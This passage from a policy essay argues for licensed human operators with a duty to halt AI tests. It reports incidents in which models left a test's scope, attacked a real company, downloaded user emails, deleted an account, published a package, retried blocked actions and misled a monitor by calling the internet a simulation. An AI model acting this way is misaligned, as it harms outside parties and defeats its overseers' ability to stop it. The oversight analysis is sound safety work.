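Claude Opus 4.7 gave less warning. After about 1,800 actions against its proper target, it found a real company with almost the same name and attacked it within 22 actions. That company was also attacked in three other runs of the same test.

#### Which trigger would have applied?

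Anthropic's instructions didn't specify which systems were in scope, so a person on shift would have had no list to check. The closest thing to a limit was a statement that the models had no internet access. That statement was false, and it didn't include an instruction to stop if the models turned out to have access.

The practices Anthropic introduced in August supply the missing trigger. Organizations that run these tests must now state the permitted targets and network boundaries, phrase them as instructions, and monitor each run in real time. If a run leaves its scope, the monitor must alert a person and end the exercise. Under that rule, Mythos 5's run would have ended at about action 30. Another practice is to check beforehand that the task can be completed. This solves part of the problem of missing targets, but it wouldn't catch a target that disappears during the run, which needs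 a separate trigger.

#### Would a halt have come in time?

Each run took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. If Mythos 5 worked at an even pace, between 7 and 25 hours passed from its first contact with the internet to the package's publication, which was enough time for even an operator who had to be woken up to stop it.

Under the same assumption, Opus 4.7 started a bulk download of users' email addresses 7 to 25 minutes after it discovered the real company. It deleted a user's account roughly 30 to 90 minutes after the discovery. A person at the panel might have prevented the download and would probably have prevented the deletion. Only an automatic block could reliably have prevented the first attack.

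Halting Mythos 5 after the package was published would have done less good. The package stayed online for about an hour, until PyPI's security systems removed it, and stopping the model wouldn't have taken it down sooner. A halt could still have kept the model out of the security company's database.

#### Would the operator have believed the evidence?

In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 kept describing the internet as a simulation. This misled one of Anthropic's monitors, a Claude model that reviews transcripts after the event. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't. A tired person reading the same transcript at night could also be misled.

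But hiding the reasoning isn't a general solution. The monitor caught the internal research model only because it eventually described the harm it had done. A record of network connections would have been better evidence in both cases, because it doesn't depend on how the model interprets its situation. The crew at Three Mile Island had no such direct evidence about their relief valve.

The operator also needs a control that ends the run, because telling the model to stay in scope works only briefly. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with a reminder of the permitted targets, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the latest message, but only 40% of the time if three turns of its own activity followed. Blocking individual actions doesn't reliably stop the model either. One of Anthropic's product safeguards would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions, but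 in a few replays the model often responded to a block by trying something similar.

A trigger can also be too sensitive. The classifiers that protect Anthropic's public models would have stopped all three main incidents. But they also react to the test instructions, which call for hacking, so an operator required to halt whenever they were triggered could never run the test.

#### Was authority the problem?

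Anthropic's staff found worrying transcripts on July 23 and stopped all their cybersecurity tests the same day, so they evidently had the authority to halt and were willing to use it. Before then, nobody had been looking at the right record. As at Hanbit 1, more authority to stop would not have helped someone who didn't know there was a reason to.

A license would have helped only if it came with a requirement to staff the operator's post and connect an alarm to it. No one could have watched everything. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs, and spending five minutes on each would take 11,750 hours, or about six years of full-time work. The operator's job would be to respond to alarms and check that they worked.

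### A scheme, for illustration

The following sketch covers security tests and training runs in which a model can use tools that might reach external systems. It is one possible design, and no company or government has adopted it.

At least one licensed operator is on duty whenever such a run is active. An outside body tests license candidates on replays of past incidents, and the Mythos 5 transcript, which Anthropic published, would make a good first exercise. Covering one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, so the company needs at least five operators working 40-hour weeks. Operators keep their licenses if they change jobs.

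**When they must halt.** The operator has to end the run if any of these happens:

1. The system connects to anything outside its written scope, or uses a password or access key that nobody issued for the task.
2. The monitoring or the independent log stops working, or someone changes it without approval.
3. The task becomes impossible, or the system tries to end it and can't.
4. The operator believes that the run is causing serious harm outside the test, or is about to.

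The operator has no discretion over the first three, which are matters of fact, but the fourth is the operator's judgment, which doesn't have to be proved right.

When any of the first three triggers occurs, software automatically cuts the network connection, cancels the access keys, ends the run and preserves the log. The operator has a separate stop control on different equipment, so a fault in the monitor can't disable both. The company tests the two separately because at Salem in 1983 a working manual trip hid the failure of the automatic one.

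Within a day, someone outside the project reviews whether the operator followed the rule. A good-faith halt can't count against the operator's pay or promotion, even if it proves needless. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Toyota's andon cord as a precedent, since any worker may pull it to stop the production line without fear of punishment. The reviewers also sample runs that nobody halted, to look for triggers that people missed or explained away. Two people must sign to dismiss a warning, because Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid warnings about training environments as false alarms.

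The operator can't restart the run alone. A second licensed person who doesn't work on the project must confirm that the staff understand the cause, have fixed it, and have tested both ways of stopping. If the system reached someone else's computers, the outside body must agree as well. Anthropic did something similar internally after its April freeze. It had flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems, and each repaired environment needed a new certification before returning to use. OpenAI's experience shows the risk of restarting too soon. After its agents set up an unauthorized message board, the company wiped the board and rebuilt the service it ran on, but the agents built another within days of the tests resuming.

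A hosted model would need a different automatic stop, one that uses the staged shutdown described above. The first trigger would also need rewriting, because customers' agents routinely connect to outside systems for legitimate reasons.

### The case for a personal duty

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people lose control of AI by delegating it, one decision at a time, in organizations where nobody is in a position to say no. They want a named person responsible for every important decision and a stop that somebody has used or tested. They also propose an outside supervisor who can halt a short list of actions, doesn't report to the chief executive, and is paid from a fund that all the participating companies contribute to.

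The power to stop something may need a duty attached, because when nobody in particular is responsible for using it, each person can assume that someone else will act. Perez describes an accident that illustrates this. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Anyone could have pressed the marked stop button, but riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later.

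Perez also examined 1,213 recorded incidents of harm from AI, which two language models had classified, and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. This finding only partly supports a duty to halt. In many of the incidents that involved false information or economic harm, somebody could have intervened but lacked clear authority, and a legal duty might help there. When the system acted autonomously, there was usually no practical means of stopping it, and licensing an operator would not help until somebody built one.

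A license might also help an employee stand up to a manager. Sharma calls professional standards a shield against company directives, because breaking them would expose both the engineer and the employer to legal action. At Watts Bar, however, a shift manager with a senior license still gave in. But the operators there had to argue about an uncertain risk, and it is easier to refuse when a written trigger has already been met.

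### The case against

#### Nobody has agreed on the limits

The scholar Bryan Choi has considered treating software engineers as professionals in malpractice cases. According to Sharma, he doubts that this approach would suit AI engineers, because their field is young and has no consensus on standards. Sharma replies that this is the reason to create a profession, which would force the field to mature. Medicine and law also started with crude rules against the worst practices and refined them over time.

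The reply works for containment, since experts don't need a complete theory of AI risk to agree that a sealed test shouldn't contact the internet. It is much weaker for a training run in which a model shows hints of deception, because an examiner can't fairly mark an answer wrong when experts disagree about it. A license should therefore start with narrow duties such as containment and add others only as experts come to agree on them.

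#### Operators would become scapegoats

A company could give one employee a vague duty and a screen full of alarms, then blame that person when something went wrong. Rosenbacke and colleagues recognize this danger. They want a named person to be responsible for each decision so that responsibility isn't lost in a committee, but they don't want one person to answer for an institution's failure. Under their approach, reviewers would judge whether a decision was reasonable given the evidence available at the time. Otherwise, they warn, people behave like a surgeon who protects a good survival rate by refusing the sickest patients.

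Sharma adds that other experts would testify about whether an engineer had met the profession's standards, and that employers would probably pay for malpractice insurance. Insurance covers damages, but not the loss of a license or reputation. The better protection is to penalize the company separately, and more heavily, when it leaves the post understaffed, ignores broken alarms or presses an operator to continue. Without such penalties, this objection would be a good reason to refuse the job.

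#### People are too slow

Opus 4.7 found and attacked the wrong company in only 22 actions, and future systems will probably be faster. For an attack like that, the objection is correct, and the automatic stop has to halt the system. But many failures develop slowly. OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorized traffic in May 2026 but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat those two months as a warning that understanding lags behind events. A fixed trigger reduces the need for operators to understand what they are seeing, since the traffic alone would have required a halt in May.

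Human operators could also become less necessary as the automatic layer improves. But Part 53 sets requirements that a reactor must meet before it can stop relying on its operators, and no AI developer has yet shown that its most capable models meet comparable ones. Even if a developer does, the operator should keep a separate control.

#### Established companies would capture the license

Sharma acknowledges that licensing can protect the people and companies already in a business, but argues that licensing companies or products strengthens incumbents, while licensed individuals can leave to start competitors. That mobility helps with the supply of qualified people but not with the cost of employing them. Five operators would be a trivial expense for a company with thousands of staff but a heavy one for a company with twenty. Requiring an operator only during high-risk runs would ease the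 burden, since a small company could hire one for a few days.

Large companies could also shape the rules. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn of triggers written so that they never apply, and of supervisors the company can dismiss. Paying the outside body from a common fund would deal with the risk of dismissal. Preventing empty triggers is harder, because the body needs people who know how these systems work, and many of them work for the companies whose operators it would license.
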